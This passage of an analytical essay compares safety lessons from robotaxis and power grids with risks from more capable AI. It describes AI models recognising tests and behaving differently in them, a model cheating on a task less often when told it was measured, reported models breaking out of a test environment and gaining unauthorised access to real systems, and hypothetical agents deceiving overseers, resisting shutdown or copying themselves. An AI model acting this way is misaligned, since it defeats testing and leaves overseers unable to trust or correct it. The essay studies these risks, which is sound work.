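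| AI needs maintenance | A Cruise car that hit an articulated bus after misjudging where its back end was | The company's explanation of one crash |
| AI affects the systems around it | About 20 Cruise cars that lost their connection and caused a traffic jam | An observed stoppage |

Later evidence supports some of these lessons better than others. The crashes behind the first lesson show that software makes dangerous mistakes, but not that it makes as many as human drivers do. Waymo's cars have since had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Cummings also wrote that self-driving cars had about twice the human rate of rear-end collisions, but IIHS found no such excess for Waymo. The fifth lesson has held up best. More than two years after she published it, the San Francisco blackout stalled Waymo's fleet.

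Cummings extends the lessons to language models because they, like self-driving cars, make statistical guesses based on training examples. This similarity is a good reason to expect both to fail in surprising ways and to need updates. It is a weaker basis for her third lesson, in which she wrote that language models could not cope with missing information or judge whether their estimates were good enough. Today's models can often ask for a missing fact or check an answer with a calculation, though not reliably.

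Xiao and colleagues give another reason to expect similar failures from better models. A model's data leave out part of reality, and its formal goal leaves out part of what people want. More training on the same data and goal may produce only "a more polished but still structurally flawed solution". During Winter Storm Fern, for example, PJM had no central source for overnight school closures, so better training on its existing data would not have revealed them. But a more capable agent might have searched for the announcements itself, so greater capability can sometimes make up for missing data.

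### Lessons about organisations

The case for applying old lessons to new AI is strongest when the lessons are about organisations. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) compares AI development with disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. It rejects the idea that AI is too new for traditional safety methods, and argues that organisations often knew about the hazards behind past disasters but did not act on them.

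In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to companies building the most advanced AI. Before the *Challenger* disaster, engineers had seen the shuttle's rubber seals damaged on earlier flights, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Barkett and colleagues see the same false reassurance in AI companies, along with commercial pressure, poor communication between departments and weak outside oversight. Cruise's failure to tell regulators about the dragging shows that a robotaxi company can have some of these problems too.

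Barkett and colleagues chose their three case studies for their detailed records. They acknowledge that the cases show how organisations drift towards failure, but not how often that drift ends in disaster. The comparison leaves out companies that faced the same pressures without an accident.

### What might make more capable AI different

A load forecasting model predicts electricity demand and has no goal to pursue in the world. A robotaxi's planner does choose actions, but it only picks the best-scoring path for the next few seconds and gains nothing by misleading Waymo's engineers. A more capable agent with a long-term goal might gain from deceiving the people who could switch it off, including by hiding the cause of a failure, which crash investigators have never had to deal with in a car.

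The damage from cars and grids also has physical limits. A robotaxi can hurt only people near it, although a shared fault can affect a whole fleet. Spain restored power within a day. An agent that could copy itself to other computers and act through the internet would not have these limits.

Cars also fail often enough for engineers to learn from small incidents. Suppose small incidents happen *k* times as often as disasters, independently and at steady rates. On average, *k* small incidents occur before the first disaster, and the chance that the disaster comes without any warning is

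1 / (*k* + 1)

That chance is about 1% if *k* is 100 and 50% if *k* is 1. Schools in Austin and Atlanta recorded 29 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars, apparently without a collision, so *k* seems to be fairly high for that fault. A capable AI that waited until it expected to succeed could bring *k* close to zero, because it would avoid the small failures that might expose it.

Advanced AI has shown some warning signs so far. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. Anthropic found these incidents only by reviewing its test records, so other companies could have missed similar ones. Warning signs in current models also don't guarantee that a more capable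 model would show any.

### When a system can recognise a test

Safety engineers normally assume that a component behaves the same way in a test as in use. Volkswagen violated this assumption by programming diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust gases on ordinary roads.

Recent frontier models often voice suspicion that they are in a test, as Hsu and Arnesen note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026). If a model recognises a fraction *q* of its tests and always behaves safely in those, only the remaining tests can reveal a problem. By the 3/*n* rule, *n* tests without a violation then show only that its violation rate in real use is below about

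3 / (*n* × (1 − *q*))

With 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 1 in 1,000 if the model recognises none of them (*q* = 0) and 1 in 100 if it recognises 90%. If it recognises every test, even a million clean tests would show nothing about real use. The tester usually doesn't know *q*.

Models don't always behave better in tests, however. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models' choices in safety tests at OpenAI with similar choices in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose shifted its results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted them in opposite directions.

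A small experiment had a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task measured agents' behaviour. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative. The two studies suggest that test results can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, is the closest equivalent to measuring a car's exhaust on the road.

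### Two theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He called a system complex if its parts interact in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see, and tightly coupled if one failure quickly leads to another, with little slack to stop it. A common example is the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open and contradictory instrument readings misled the operators.

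The engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. In her view, an accident can happen even when every part works, if the people and equipment controlling the system let it reach a dangerous state. Those people include managers and regulators as well as operators. Engineers should identify the dangerous states in advance, then redesign the system so that it can't reach them or can recover if it does.

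Suppose a fleet of 10,000 robotaxis charges from the grid, each at 100 kilowatts, whenever the electricity price falls below a set level. When it does, they all start at once, adding 1,000 megawatts of demand. The price rises, so they all stop, and the price falls again. Demand could swing by 1,000 megawatts every few minutes, even though every car and the market software work as designed.

Perrow's theory predicts that some interactions like this will surprise everyone, however carefully each company works. The best protection is slack, such as larger reserves and slower automatic responses. Under Leveson's approach, engineers would look for the danger beforehand by asking what happens if demand changes suddenly. They could then make each car wait a random time of up to half an hour, which would slow the increase to about 33 MW a minute. Someone would need the authority to impose that delay,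 because neither the robotaxi company nor the grid operator controls both systems.

The San Francisco blackout fits both theories. Waymo's safety check at dark traffic lights helped stall its fleet, the kind of interaction Perrow describes. But Waymo was later able to drop the check in blacked-out areas, which suggests that better control could have prevented much of the trouble.

Perrow's theory fits the Iberian blackout well, since the final cascade took only 24 seconds. Grid software that reacted in milliseconds could leave staff even less time to step in. Leveson's approach better explains the 2003 blackout that began in Ohio, where operators had an hour to act but didn't know that their alarms had failed. Her approach predicts that AI will make a grid more dangerous mainly where it misleads staff about the grid's condition or where nobody is clearly responsible for its errors.

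Some evidence favours Leveson's more hopeful view. Kroll and colleagues cite research on "high-reliability organizations", which can maintain good safety records despite imperfect equipment because their staff check each other's work and investigate small irregularities. But neither theory predicts how often accidents will happen, so a few years without one can't refute Perrow's.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that applying Perrow's theory to a particular use of AI requires describing the relevant interactions, not just calling the system complex. *The Missing Variable* (2025) takes a compatible view of AI that advises human operators, recommending that accident investigators examine the operators, the AI and the organisation together. In a control room, that would mean recording what the model predicted, what staff saw and who had approved the model.

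Leveson's approach would be harder to apply to an AI that resisted control, because the AI would work against the safeguards. Engineers would then have to design safeguards to withstand an opponent, as computer security specialists already do.

### Which lessons carry over

When assessing a system, knowing how a different system can fail is more useful than knowing that it has a good record. Boeing argued to regulators that the 737 MAX's new flight control software had already worked well in a military tanker. The 737 MAX version differed in important ways, and it contributed to two fatal crashes. Barkett and colleagues therefore recommend treating past successful deployments of AI as "precedent rather than proof".

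Some lessons from cars and grids still apply to more capable AI. For example, staff could still compare a much better load forecast with actual demand the next day. The lessons become unreliable when a system can hide its failures or cause irreversible harm.

| Lesson from cars and grids | Does it apply to more capable AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Units running the same software can fail together | Yes | Many copies of one model share its flaws |
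| An update can break unrelated behaviour | Yes | Engineers can't fully trace what retraining changes |
| People supervise a usually reliable system badly | Yes | Attention drifts more as errors become rarer |
| Commercial pressure can weaken safety checks | Yes | The pressure acts on companies, whatever they build |
| Put fixed limits around a learned component | Only if engineers can define the limits and the system can't get around them | A power line has a known capacity, but nobody can define every harmful action |
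| Stop when uncertain | Only if stopping is safe and the system doesn't resist it | An agent might pursue its goal better by staying on |
| Test before use and release gradually | Only if faults appear in tests or cause small, visible harm first | A system that recognises tests could hide its faults until after its release |
| Software can't exercise judgement under uncertainty | No, not as a general rule | This describes the abilities of particular systems, which can improve |
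| Use past crash rates to estimate risk | No | They measure one task under known conditions |
| Correct each failure after it happens | No, if the harm is irreversible | Nobody may be able to make the correction |
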